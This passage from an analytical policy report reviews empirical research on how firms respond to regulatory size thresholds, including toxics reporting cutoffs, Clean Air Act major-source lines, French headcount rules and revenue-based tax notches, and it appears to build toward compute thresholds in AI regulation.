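| Unchanged forever | 31% | 38% |

Bennear's best-known result, that up to 40 percent of the reported fall may be artificial, comes from comparing the top and bottom rows. For total releases, the difference between them is 23 of the 54 percentage points, or 43 percent of the fall. For on-site releases, it is 47 percent.

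These are worst cases. Under the middle assumption, about a third of the fall in total releases is artificial, compared with only 9 percent of the fall in on-site releases. The threshold therefore probably matters much less for on-site releases than the headline figure suggests. On-site releases are the better measure of pollution at the plant, since shipping waste to a recycler isn't polluting in the ordinary sense.

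The estimated decline also depends on the starting year. Reported total releases fell by 37 percent between 1990 and 1999, but under the worst-case assumption they fell by less than 1 percent, so nearly all of the improvement could be an artefact. The 40 percent figure starts in 1991 because reported off-site releases rose between 1990 and 1991. On-site releases fell by at least 43 percent from 1990 even in the worst case, so we can be fairly confident that they declined.

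The result also depends on the model's estimates for plants that gave no reason for no longer reporting. If only plants that said they had dropped below the threshold are counted, the worst case is 15 percent of the fall in total releases and 17 percent of the fall in on-site releases. But this assumes that every plant that gave no reason released nothing after it stopped reporting, which is hard to believe because two-thirds of the plants that answered were still using the chemical. Assuming that releases stayed constant overstates them, though perhaps not by much for plants close to the threshold. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting, and its releases were then 796 pounds higher on average than in its last report before the gap.

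It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Bennear expected plants just above the threshold to manage their use to fall below it, as some managers adjust their accounts to show a small profit instead of a small loss. Her model's results fit that explanation, but they also fit ordinary year-to-year variation, because a plant using 10,500 pounds is far more likely than one using 50,000 to fall below 10,000 by chance. Massachusetts doesn't collect use figures below the threshold, so nobody can check for a cluster there. A gap just above the threshold would suggest deliberate avoidance, but the paper looks at plants that stopped reporting, not at the distribution of use. It measures how badly a threshold can distort the statistics, whatever made the plants cross it.

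### Which plants look clean

The distortion is worse when people use the inventory to compare plants. EPA ranks states and industries by their releases, and campaign groups publish lists of the worst polluters. Bennear sorted the Massachusetts plants into four grades, from "excellent" to "poor", first by their reported releases and then with worst-case estimates of the missing releases added. Two-thirds of the "excellent" plants got a lower grade the second time, while only about a quarter of the "poor" plants got a higher grade.

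The paper says that 45 percent of grades for total releases changed overall. The counts in its table imply 55 percent, because only 2,950 of the 6,590 grades stayed the same. The 45 percent figure seems to be the share that didn't change. When Bennear counted only plants that had given a reason, 25 percent of the grades were wrong, including a third of the "excellent" ones and 7 percent of the "poor" ones.

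The errors mostly affect plants that appear clean. Such a plant may have low releases or unreported ones, and the inventory doesn't show which. A plant listed among the largest polluters is there because of releases it reported. An inspector could therefore use the rankings to find large polluters, but would be unwise to skip a plant because it appears clean.

Dividing a plant's releases by the number of chemicals it reports doesn't correct for chemicals that drop out of its reports. Bennear gives the example of a plant that releases 200 pounds of one chemical, 200 of another and 150 of a third, an average of 183 pounds. If it stops reporting the first, the average falls to 175 pounds, even if nothing has changed at the plant. She recommends also measuring a policy's effect on the number of chemicals a plant reports. If the policy reduces reported releases without changing that number, the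 reduction is more likely to be real.

Bennear declined to extend her percentages to the whole country. Plants in Massachusetts reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, against 166,000 elsewhere, so more of them may have been near the threshold. However, the federal thresholds are higher, which could leave more releases unreported. According to another paper in the same proceedings, 50 of the 21,000 facilities reporting in 1999 accounted for 31 percent of national releases. Those 50 were probably far above any threshold, so national totals should be less distorted than those in Massachusetts. Rankings of small plants could still be badly wrong. When EPA lowered the threshold for lead, thousands more facilities reported it.

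### Safer plants and displaced risk

Some plants that leave a program have become safer. *Best practices examples; safer and more secure chemicals and processes*, an outside submission hosted by OSHA, describes sites that no longer file risk management plans because they have removed extremely hazardous substances. In surveys, some sites said they did this partly because of what they had learned while complying with the program. OSHA lists the submission under environmental, community and labour groups, which have a view to promote, but it is plausible that a company that has had to work out how far a toxic cloud could travel would look harder for an alternative.

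Replacing a listed substance helps only if the replacement is less dangerous. In 2013, ammonium nitrate, which wasn't on the program's list, exploded at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. According to a paper in the 2004 proceedings, the same concern applies to the Toxics Release Inventory, because a manager can improve a plant's figures by switching to an unlisted chemical.

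Smaller stocks reduce the worst accident a site can have, but they can add risk elsewhere. For example, a plant that uses 180,000 pounds a year of a chemical with a 10,000-pound threshold needs ten full deliveries a year with an 18,000-pound tank and twenty with a 9,000-pound tank. The smaller tank halves the largest possible release from the tank, but doubles the number of truck trips past homes and the number of unloadings in which a hose could fail. The Risk Management Program covers stationary sources, so it doesn't regulate trucks on the road. Ammonia refrigeration largely avoids this problem because the ammonia circulates in a closed system, so a smaller charge doesn't need more frequent refilling.

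A company could also spread its stock over several sites. A distributor with 27,000 pounds in one depot has to comply, but it would be exempt if it kept 9,000 pounds in each of three depots. The largest possible accident would be smaller, but people in three neighbourhoods would live beside a depot with no risk management plan. Whether they are worse off overall depends on how steeply harm rises with the size of a release and how many people live near each depot. The same question applies to the growth of small hog farms in Iowa under the 2003 water rules.

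For chemicals, the deregistration records can't show how often this happens, because they include the fact that a site cut its stock but not where the rest went. EPA has also acknowledged that it sometimes misses accident and safety data from deregistered sites, since they no longer have to report. It is therefore hard to tell whether the 1,215 sites that cut their stocks later had fewer accidents.

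## Factories that stay below the emissions line for major polluters

Unlike the chemical programs, US air permits record a figure for plants on both sides of the threshold, so researchers can plot the whole distribution and look for bunching just below the line. The figure is the plant's *potential to emit*, which is how much its design and permit would allow, rather than how much it actually emits.

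Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a *major source* if its potential to emit reaches a threshold, usually 100 tons for ordinary pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The threshold falls to 25 tons where the air is especially dirty, and to 10 tons in California's South Coast district. EPA treats a new plant below the threshold as a *minor source*. The test covers any stationary source of pollution, from a refinery to the backup generators at a data centre.

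A separate part of the Act covers *hazardous air pollutants*, such as benzene, which can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. A plant is a major source of these pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons a year of all of them combined. Both sets of thresholds include the numbers 10 and 25, but they trigger different duties.

Major sources of ordinary pollutants must meet tighter standards and renew their permits more often. In areas with dirty air, they must also buy offsets, which means paying another polluter to cut emissions. Minor sources avoid most of these requirements.

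### Synthetic minor sources

Suppose the spray booths in a furniture factory give off 25 pounds of solvent vapour an hour. If they ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would release 219,000 pounds, or about 110 tons. That makes the factory a major source, even though it runs the booths for only one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and releases 25 tons.

The owner can ask for a permit that limits the booths to 7,800 hours a year. This lowers the potential to emit to 97.5 tons and makes the factory a *synthetic minor source*, meaning that it is capable of emitting enough to be a major source, but the owner has accepted limits that keep it below the line. Actual emissions stay the same, because the factory was never going to use the 960 hours that the owner gave up.

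Other limits cut pollution. A permit can require a filter or an incinerator and count only the vapour that gets past it, or it can cap the amount of paint the factory uses. Even the limit on hours would matter if orders grew and the owner wanted to run the booths day and night. So a factory with synthetic minor status may have cut its emissions, promised not to expand, or changed almost nothing.

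A limit also depends on enforcement, so somebody has to log the hours and somebody else has to check the log. States issue most of these limits through their permit programs for minor sources. ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements* explains that these programs can include standard permits for a whole category of similar plants. In July 2026 EPA proposed revising the rules for public participation in these programs. Those rules matter to neighbours because the permit process may be their only chance to object to a limit that looks too loose or too hard to check.

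### The pile-ups below the lines

Ozaltun and colleagues assembled permits from nine states, covering 46,348 facilities over several decades. They have 426,968 observations, one per facility per year, or about nine per facility. Where a facility emits several pollutants, they use the one that is highest relative to its line. The line is 100 tons for 82 percent of the observations, 25 tons for 15 percent and 10 tons for 2 percent. Illinois supplies about half of the data, so the results may not describe the whole country well.

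Plants cluster just below whichever of the three lines applies to them, which makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the cause were that manufacturers happened to sell a boiler with a potential to emit of 99 tons, plants would cluster at 99 tons even where the line is 25. The number of observations overstates the independent evidence, however, because a plant with a 95-ton permit may be counted in the cluster every year for a decade without making any new decision.

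Ozaltun and colleagues combined eight measures of enforcement, including inspections, violations and penalties, into one index. They found that it is about half a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between plants) higher for major sources, the plants above the line. Part of the difference arises because the index counts the compliance certifications that major sources must file every year. But regulators also look less often at plants just below the line, many of which depend on a permit limit that needs checking.

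Ozaltun and colleagues also looked for signs that plants falsify their potential to emit. Consultants and regulators calculate this figure unit by unit, and the researchers consider it hard but not impossible to manipulate. If plants just below the line had understated their potential, their actual emissions would be an unusually large share of the reported figure. Using state emission inventories, the researchers found that the average share stays between about 18 and 22 percent from 20 tons below the line to 20 tons above it. If most plants below the line had reported half their true potential, the share there would be around 40 percent.

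This is decent evidence against widespread cheating, but it can't rule out milder forms. Plants usually estimate their own emissions for the inventories, often with the same engineering factors that go into their permits. A factor that is 20 percent too low would lower both numbers and leave the ratio unchanged.

A plant near the line typically emits only about a fifth of what its permit allows, so it can often lower its potential emissions from 110 tons to 99 without reducing its actual emissions. The slides conclude that "many large firms shrink to avoid regulation". The pile-up shows that many firms value minor status, but the permit data alone don't show how many of them shrank and how many, like the furniture factory, gave up permitted operating hours they weren't using.

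### What the 124-ton estimate means

To estimate what major-source rules cost, Ozaltun and colleagues fit a model to the bunching of plants just below the threshold. Plants in the model differ in productivity and choose how much to produce and how much output to give up to reduce emissions. All of them pay an implicit price per ton of pollution, which represents the effect of regulation. Major sources pay a higher price per ton and a fixed cost, so the threshold creates both a notch (a jump in total cost) and a kink (a change in the cost of each additional ton).

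The model predicts that, below the line, the density of plants with potential to emit P is proportional to P^(γ−1), which falls as P rises. The density spikes at the line, then drops to zero across a gap. Beyond the gap, it is proportional to T × P^(γ−1), where T depends on how much more major sources pay per ton. The researchers then add random noise because plants don't hit their targets exactly. The noise rounds off the spike and partly fills the gap.

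The smallest plant willing to be a major source emits an estimated 123.6 tons, with a standard error of 1.6, and the gap would end there. The noise is about 7.6 percent, so a plant aiming for 100 tons would typically end up between 93 and 108.

Without the rule, the marginal plant would have chosen a size above 124 tons. The 114-ton plant in the earlier example would have been the same size without the rule, because that example had only a fixed cost, which didn't affect the size of plants that complied. Here the higher price per ton makes major sources cut back too. The estimates of T (0.867) and γ (−0.517) imply that a plant's potential to emit would be T^(1/γ), or 1.32, times as high under the minor-source price as under the major-source price. The marginal plant would therefore have a potential of about 163 tons if the lighter rules applied at every size. Under the actual rules, it can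 either comply and cut its potential to 124 tons or cut it further to 100.

Whether bunching leaves the air dirtier than compliance would depends on the plant:

| Potential to emit under minor-source rules | If it complied with major-source rules | If it bunches |
|---|---|---|
| 110 tons | 84 tons | 100 tons |
| 132 tons | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| 160 tons | 122 tons | 100 tons |

In the model, bunching leaves the public worse off only when the plant started close to the line. Plants that started further above it have to cut their emissions more to escape the rules than the rules would have required.

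A weak point of the model, however, is its assumption that potential to emit is a fixed multiple of actual emissions, so that a plant can lower one only by lowering the other. The furniture factory lowered its potential to emit without lowering its actual emissions, through a permit condition that cost it nothing. If many plants did the same, getting below the line is cheaper than in the model, and the model overstates both the cost of major-source rules and the pollution that bunching prevents.

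The slides date from September 2025 and present several results as preliminary. They put the implicit price of pollution at about $400 a ton for nitrogen oxides and $3,000 for fine particles and dust. For volatile organic compounds, which include most solvents, the opening summary gives $1,000 with a question mark, while a later table gives $1,822. The researchers calculated these figures from average emissions, employment and wages, and plan to use detailed Census Bureau records later.

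Ozaltun and colleagues have not yet reported the results that would be most useful to lawmakers. They intend to simulate five alternatives: treating every plant as minor, treating every plant as major, treating every plant as minor while holding total emissions constant, choosing the best fixed cost, and moving the line to the best place. They were waiting for permission to release results based on the Census records. Until those results appear, the work is good evidence that plants bunch but provides little evidence on whether the 100-ton line does more good than harm.

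### Plants that drop back below the toxics line

Major sources of hazardous air pollutants have to meet *maximum achievable control technology* (MACT) standards, which are modelled on the best-controlled plants in their industry. The controls needed to meet these standards often bring a plant's emissions below the 10- and 25-ton lines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*. EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether such a plant can then become an *area source*, the Act's term for a plant below those lines, and drop the controls.

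In 1995 EPA adopted a policy that became known as "once in, always in". Once the first compliance deadline for a MACT standard had passed, a major source stayed major permanently, no matter how little it later emitted. EPA proposed replacing the policy in 2007 but never finalized the proposal. It withdrew the policy by memorandum in January 2018, and in November 2020 it published a rule that let a major source reclassify at any time by accepting emissions limits below the major-source thresholds.

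Suppose MACT controls cut a plant's emissions of a toxic solvent from 40 tons a year to 4. Under the 1995 policy, the plant had to keep the controls. Under the 2020 rule, it can accept a limit of 9.9 tons a year, which frees it from the MACT standard, and run its incinerator less often. Its emissions could then more than double without crossing the line for major polluters.

EPA argued that the 2020 rule was lawful because the Act defines a major source by its potential to emit "considering controls" and sets no date after which the label becomes permanent. EPA and industry also argued that the old policy discouraged plants from cutting pollution. A factory that switched to water-based paint and eliminated nearly all of its toxic solvents still had to do a major source's paperwork, so it had less reason to switch. This argument has some force, because the prospect of leaving a program can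 motivate a plant to remove the hazard.

Environmental groups read the same words differently. In comments on a later EPA proposal, Earthjustice et al. (2023) argued that a "control" has to restrain pollution, so a permit limit that lets a plant raise its emissions from 4 tons to 9.9 doesn't qualify. They also objected that the 2020 rule dropped the requirement that limits be federally enforceable, meaning that EPA could enforce them as well as a state agency. Reclassified plants can also escape monitoring and reporting through which neighbours learn what they are breathing.

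Much of this dispute depends on whether a plant can easily undo its reductions. The factory with water-based paint probably won't go back to solvents just because its legal status has changed, but an incinerator costs money to run every day. By 2023 EPA shared part of the groups' worry, writing of "significant concern" that plants with adjustable controls would get limits just below the line and then run the controls less effectively to save money. Unusually, these plants would bunch by raising their emissions to the line from well below it.

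EPA's analysis of the 2020 rule forecast that toxic emissions would rise by 919 to 1,258 tons a year. Earthjustice et al. called the analysis extraordinarily conservative, because over a longer period plants could let equipment deteriorate or switch to dirtier materials. Neither side's figure measures what reclassified plants later emitted. Total tonnage is also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one hazardous pollutant can be more harmful than a ton of another.

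A draft EPA list from September 2023 of plants that had left the major-polluter category covered 46 kinds of source. It included 23 wood-furniture plants, 16 electricity generating units, 10 chemical plants and 8 oil and gas facilities. Nearly 150 of the listed plants were in or next to neighbourhoods that a federal program had identified as disadvantaged. The list was incomplete, because EPA knew of plants that had reclassified without sending the required notice. It probably includes both plants that had stopped using toxic materials and plants that wanted to spend less on controls, just as plants deregistered from the chemical program for different reasons.

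Some advocates expected far more plants to leave the major-source category. In Earthjustice's *EPA Narrows Loophole That Allows Mega-Polluters to Dodge Control Requirements*, Jane Williams of California Communities Against Toxics, one of the groups suing over the 2020 rule, said more than half of all major sources would have avoided their duties without government action. This is a poor forecast of how many plants would have left, though it may be a fair estimate of how many could have qualified. A plant that expects to expand may prefer to remain a major source, and one that would have to keep its controls anyway gains less from leaving.

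### The 2024 restriction and its repeal

In 2023 EPA proposed that plants could still reclassify, but only if they kept their existing controls, adopted methods written into the relevant standard, or showed the permitting authority that their emissions wouldn't rise above what the major-source standard allowed. Under this proposal, the solvent plant could have reduced its paperwork, but it couldn't have raised its emissions from 4 tons to 9.9 unless its old standard already allowed that much.

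The final rule of September 2024 was narrower, applying only to sources regulated for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. For each of these pollutants, the Act requires EPA to ensure that sources responsible for at least 90 percent of emissions are subject to strict standards. Earthjustice et al. had argued that EPA couldn't count a plant towards the 90 percent and also let it leave those standards.

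Congress then disapproved the 2024 rule under the Congressional Review Act, and President Trump signed the resolution on June 20, 2025. EPA therefore can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. EPA restored the 2020 text effective January 2, 2026, so major sources can again reclassify regardless of which hazardous pollutants they emit (Illinois Lawyer Now, *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification*, 2026).

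The 2020 rule still faces a challenge from environmental groups in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case* (2025) reports that the court gave the groups until January 23, 2026 to file their opening brief. The court moved the dispute over the definition of "potential to emit" into a separate case. It also paused a Sierra Club lawsuit about the seven persistent pollutants until it decides the main case. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program listed no decision in that case as of February 11, 2026.

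EPA's policy has changed direction several times since 2018, and a court could change it again, so a company that removes its emissions controls might have to reinstall them. Plants may therefore respond less to the restored rule than they would to one they expected to last. Cheap, reversible changes, such as running an incinerator less often, are less risky than dismantling it.

### Carbon emissions and livestock

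California's carbon market sets its line by actual rather than potential emissions. Facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year must hold a permit for every ton, while those below the line are exempt. At the average auction prices over the period, which rose from $10 to $22 a ton, crossing the line would abruptly add $250,000 to $550,000 to a facility's annual costs, less the value of any permits it received for free.

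*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) used a newer version of McCrary's density test to look for a jump at 25,000 tons in the state's emissions reports from 2008 to 2021. It found no significant jump before the market began, and significant ones in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021. Four significant results in the nine years from 2013 to 2021 would be very unlikely if the years were independent and there were no real jump. The years aren't independent, since the same facilities report repeatedly, but the absence of a significant jump beforehand supports the view that the market caused the later ones.

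The evidence is less clear for 2013, the market's first year. Oumarou's chart shows more facilities just below the line in 2013 than in 2011, but 2013 isn't among the years with a significant test result. Facilities may have responded gradually, or the effect may be small enough that the test sometimes misses it.

Most of the response seems to come from new facilities. When Oumarou kept only facilities that were already reporting in 2011, the cluster in the 2013 chart disappeared, and the test was significant only in 2017 and 2021. His explanation is that existing facilities have already bought their furnaces and boilers, while a new one can choose equipment that keeps it exempt. But "new" means absent from the 2011 data, which includes facilities that already existed but started reporting later. A change in who had to report could explain extra facilities below the line, but wouldn't by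 itself explain a sudden drop exactly at 25,000 tons.

The exempt facilities contribute little to California's total emissions. On average they were about 40 percent of the facilities in the data but produced only 1.12 percent of the emissions, and by 2020 they were half of the facilities and produced 1.5 percent. Oumarou's model suggests that abolishing the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2 percent and output by 0.05 percent without giving up the environmental goal, because production would shift towards more efficient firms. The cost of monitoring hundreds of small emitters could use up some of these small gains.

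Livestock farmers face a similar choice when they build. Under the Clean Water Act, hog farms have extra duties once they hold 2,500 animals, so a farmer planning a new barn can build it for 2,400. Sneeringer and Key, who studied the Act's size limits for livestock farms, also reported evidence that operators stay below them to avoid regulation. The smaller hog farms that entered the industry in Iowa after 2003 fit this pattern. A farmer who already houses 5,000 hogs has much less to gain from getting under the limit, because half of the barns would stand empty.

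## Headcount and turnover limits

The size of the cluster of companies just below France's much-studied 50-employee threshold depends on which official records a researcher uses, even though headcount seems hard to adjust because a person either works at a company or doesn't. Potential to emit seems easier to adjust, since a furniture factory can lower it by giving up operating hours it never planned to use.

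### What starts at 50 employees in France

Under the rules of 2015, a French company that reached 50 employees had to hold elections for a works council, which represents staff to management. The company had to give the council a room, a yearly budget of 0.2 percent of payroll, and 20 paid hours a month for each of three members. It also had to set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan for staff.

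Tax returns show far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, which they revised in 2016, used this drop to estimate what the duties cost, with data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, more able managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α who employs n people at wage w earns a profit of:

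- αf(n) − wn with up to 49 employees
- αf(n) − τwn − F with 50 or more

Output depends on f(n), which grows more slowly as the number of employees, n, increases. F is the fixed cost of the duties, and τ raises the cost of every employee. A manager who would earn more with 49 employees than with any number above the threshold stops hiring at 49.

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the number of firms normally falls with size along a nearly straight line. Firms that stop at 49 employees create a bulge below the threshold and a valley above it. The extra cost per employee also shrinks every firm beyond the valley, so the line continues there at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues used the size of that shift to estimate that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

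They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, but estimate that it would be only 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. France's high minimum wage and powerful unions limit pay cuts, so more people lose their jobs when firms want fewer workers. In the model, workers lose the most, and small firms gain because they pay lower wages without bearing the duties.

### Hiring stops and false headcounts

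Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that so many firms really stop at 49 employees. Employers report their own headcount on the tax return, where it generally doesn't affect their tax and the tax authorities don't check it. Payroll records are more reliable because employers must declare the dates and hours of every job to the social security system and risk heavy fines for errors. When Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from the payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

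Different definitions of headcount could explain part of the difference. On the tax return, companies report the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, while labour law counts part-timers in proportion to their hours. A company with 40 full-time and 16 half-time employees therefore has 56 employees on the tax return and 48 under labour law. To account for this, Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt the tax-return figure from payroll records, using the tax return's definition, and still found no spike.

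They then compared the two figures for each firm. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared exactly the number in the payroll records, so carelessness is common. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent as actual size approached 50. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. The pattern is still visible among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

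Alternatively, the tax figures could be right and the payroll counts noisy. The payroll data would then list some firms with 49 employees as having 50 and others as having 48, so there should also be a spike in firms that seem to overstate their size by one. Askenazy and colleagues looked for that spike and didn't find it.

A false headcount on a tax return doesn't change a company's legal duty to set up a works council, because labour law uses its own count, but it can still help the company avoid having one. Outside unions and most employees can't see the payroll records, but they can look up the declared headcount online. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared number reaches 50, but hardly changes when the full-time-equivalent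 number from payroll records reaches 50. Causation may partly run the other way, since a company that already has a works council has less reason to hide its size.

Even the legal count of employees can be disputed for years. One French company paid no profit share for 2005, saying it had too few employees to owe one. An auditor for its works council counted 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. Workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in 2017.

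Askenazy and colleagues also estimated what the duties cost. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for firms above the threshold, a gap of about €55,000 for a company of 50. They attribute €40,000 of this gap to works councils and profit sharing, but that figure seems to include an arithmetic error. They put a council's budget, set at 0.2 percent of payroll, at €29,000, which would require a payroll of €14.5 million. At the €20 an hour they use elsewhere, 50 full-time employees cost about €1.6 million, so the budget would be about €3,200. With that correction, the two duties account for roughly €30,000 of the gap. Much of this money goes to staff, so it is a loss to the owners but not necessarily to the economy.

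A 2.3 percent tax on the same payroll would be about €37,000, so the two studies roughly agree on the cost to a company with 50 employees. The estimate for the whole economy also depends on the cost rising with every additional employee in larger firms. Garicano and colleagues inferred this from a downward shift in the line above 50, which appears in the tax returns but not in the payroll counts. They say their results hold when they allow for evasion, and they checked them against a payroll-based count. Still, the absence of the shift from the payroll counts is a good reason to doubt the 3.4 percent figure.

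### The five-year rule of 2019

France changed its headcount rules in May 2019 with the PACTE law. Since January 2020, a company has counted as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats. One full year below the threshold restarts the count. The rule applies to profit sharing and other duties, but not to works councils, which still depend on the labour code's own count. The law also moved several duties from 20 employees to 50, including a contribution to a housing fund, which raised the cost of crossing 50 even as the five-year rule delayed it.

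Some members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, wanted three years instead of five. They warned that companies would plan several years ahead to avoid the duties. For example, a company with 52 employees could let a few contracts lapse in the fifth year, spend that year at 49, and start again.

France Stratégie, a government policy institute, evaluated the reform with data up to 2022 in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025). The evaluation found the same conflict between sources. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms had 49 employees and only 537 had 50. Payroll records showed no marked cluster under any of the several definitions the researchers used.

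Mikayelyan and colleagues did find a broader bulge in the payroll data. They fitted a straight line to the logarithmic chart, leaving out firm sizes from 30 to 70, and found about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicted in an average year. If all the extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15 percent more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018. These estimates assume that firm sizes would follow the straight line if there were no threshold, and the researchers accept that other economic or institutional causes could bend it.

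Growth rates are some evidence that the threshold holds firms back well before they reach 49 employees. The table shows the share of firms that reached the next multiple of ten within three years.

| Employees at the start | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 16% | 20% |
| 30 to 35 | 21% | 25% |
| 40 to 45 | 20% | 27% |
| 50 to 55 | 26% | 33% |
| 60 to 65 | 32% | 39% |

The share of firms that grow should rise with size, because adding five employees is a smaller step for a larger firm. In the earlier period, it stops rising at 40 to 45 employees, just below the threshold of 50. Firms of that size grew more often in the later period, but so did firms with 50 to 65 employees, which were already above the threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute the increase to the strong job market and found no effect of the reform.

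It is too early to conclude that the five-year rule doesn't work. Crossing the threshold immediately became cheaper, so some response could have appeared by 2022, but the pandemic disrupted hiring during those years. A company that first crossed in 2020 would not complete five years until the end of 2024, so the data can't show whether companies drop below the threshold in the fifth year.

The spike in the tax returns did shrink. In 2017, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. By 2022, that figure had risen to 52. The five-year rule may have made employers less afraid to declare 50, but the figure had already reached 45 in 2019, before the rule took effect. Since 2018 the social security agencies have also sent each employer an official headcount, which may have led some to correct their tax returns.

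Mikayelyan and colleagues checked three ways a company could grow without reaching the 50-employee threshold: splitting into subsidiaries, buying machines instead of hiring, and using trainees and apprentices, who don't count toward it. None became noticeably more common near 50. Splitting may not help much, because related companies can count as a single unit, by court ruling or by agreement, with their employees added together. The researchers lacked the data to study outsourcing, which earlier research had identified as a way around the thresholds.

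### Effects far from the line

The threshold may have a substantial effect even though the payroll data show no cluster, because small delays in growth can add up over decades. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) show this with a simple model in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*. If a share q of small firms becomes large each year and a share h of large firms becomes small, the long-run share of large firms is q/(q + h). With q at 5 percent and h at 20 percent, 20 percent of firms are large in the long run. If a threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have grown, q falls to 4 percent and the long-run share of large firms falls to 16.7 percent.

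They applied a fuller version of the model to Finland, where from 1973 to 2009 firms paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher if their yearly capital depreciation (the amount written off as equipment and buildings lose value) exceeded €50,500. They estimate that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18 percent, with a shortfall even at more than eight times the limit, and lowered employment, capital and value added at the affected firms by about 10 percent. Their forecast of the size distribution without the threshold used only data from before its abolition and closely matched the actual distribution afterwards.

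A threshold can greatly reduce real activity without causing many firms to cluster just below it. However, the Finnish model predicts a sudden drop in the number of firms at the threshold, and French payroll counts show no such drop at 50 employees. This is evidence that the French barrier is weaker than Finland's, although errors by French employers who can't calculate their legal headcount exactly might spread the drop over several firm sizes.

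### Companies that split or report less turnover

Turnover limits are the closest precedent for revenue tests in AI laws. Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989 with preferential treatment for small businesses. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax and found a cluster just below the eligibility threshold. The cluster was absent before 1989, so the tax is its most likely cause.

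Onji attributes the bunching to large firms that "masquerade" as several small ones by incorporating parts of the business separately. If the limit were 500 million yen, a company with sales of 800 million could put its shops in one corporation and its wholesale trade in another, each with sales of 400 million. Customers would notice no difference, but both corporations would qualify as small.

Splitting was widespread and began soon after the tax did. Even so, in the working paper *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, Onji (2008) attributed only 3.4 percent of the revenue lost through the small-business preference in 1990 to splitting. Most of the rest presumably went to businesses that would have been small anyway. Onji concluded that splitting was unfair to firms that hadn't done it, but that the loss of economic efficiency was probably not severe.

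In Costa Rica, firms mainly changed the figures they reported. The country taxes profit at a rate that depends on revenue, so a little more revenue can raise the tax on all of a firm's profit. Bachas and Soto (2021), in *Corporate Taxation under Weak Enforcement*, separated changes in revenue from changes in costs by studying bunching at the revenue thresholds and comparing firms on either side of them. Firms facing the higher rate reported slightly less revenue and considerably higher costs.

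The resulting elasticity of taxable profit is 3 to 5, which is very large. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to changes in either. If a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, adding 4 to its reported costs reduces its reported profit by a fifth, from 20 to 16. An earlier draft, *Not(ch) Your Average Tax System* (Bachas and Soto, 2016), explains that where evasion is possible, firms can both understate revenue and overstate costs.

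An elasticity of 3 to 5 would badly overstate the likely response to a law with a threshold based only on revenue, because firms can't get below a revenue threshold by inflating their costs. The small fall in revenue is the better guide, but it doesn't show how many Costa Rican firms sold less and how many left sales off their books. It was also a response to a tax on profit, so a safety duty with a different cost could produce a larger or smaller response.

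### Spending with a new label

China's tax cuts for research show how much firms can do by reclassifying expenses. A firm qualifies if it spends more than a required share of its sales on research and development, and the required share depends on how large its sales are. Firms want to be above this threshold, so they have a reason to overstate the share they spend.

Suppose a firm with sales of 100 million yuan needs to spend 4 percent of them on research but spends 3 percent. It can hire more engineers or book 1 million yuan of office costs as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records and found that firms did both. Using a model, they estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled and the rest was real. They also calculate that doubling research spending would raise a firm's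 productivity by 9 percent. The 24.2 percent figure depends on the model, but the tax records also support the finding that relabelling explains part of the rise in reported research spending.

Comparing two measures of the same firms at the same threshold gives the best evidence of which quantities respond most. In France, declared headcount spikes sharply at 49, but the payroll count doesn't. In Costa Rica, reported costs moved much more than revenue. Both results fit Slemrod's ranking, in which accounting responds more readily than real activity. They suggest that firms at other thresholds will also first adjust whatever they can relabel or divide, and that quantities that are expensive to change will respond less.

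How easily a firm can relabel something depends partly on who else has a record of it. French employers misstate their headcount on a form that nobody checks, but apparently not in the payroll records that determine their employees' pensions. Revenue is an intermediate case. Hiding a sale is risky because customers have their own records of what they paid, but a group of companies can often choose which of its members makes the sale. Given enough time, firms also adjust quantities that are expensive to change. Finland's threshold was in place for 36 years, long enough for small delays in investment to leave firms with about a tenth less capital.

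## Sizing and counting a training run under a compute line

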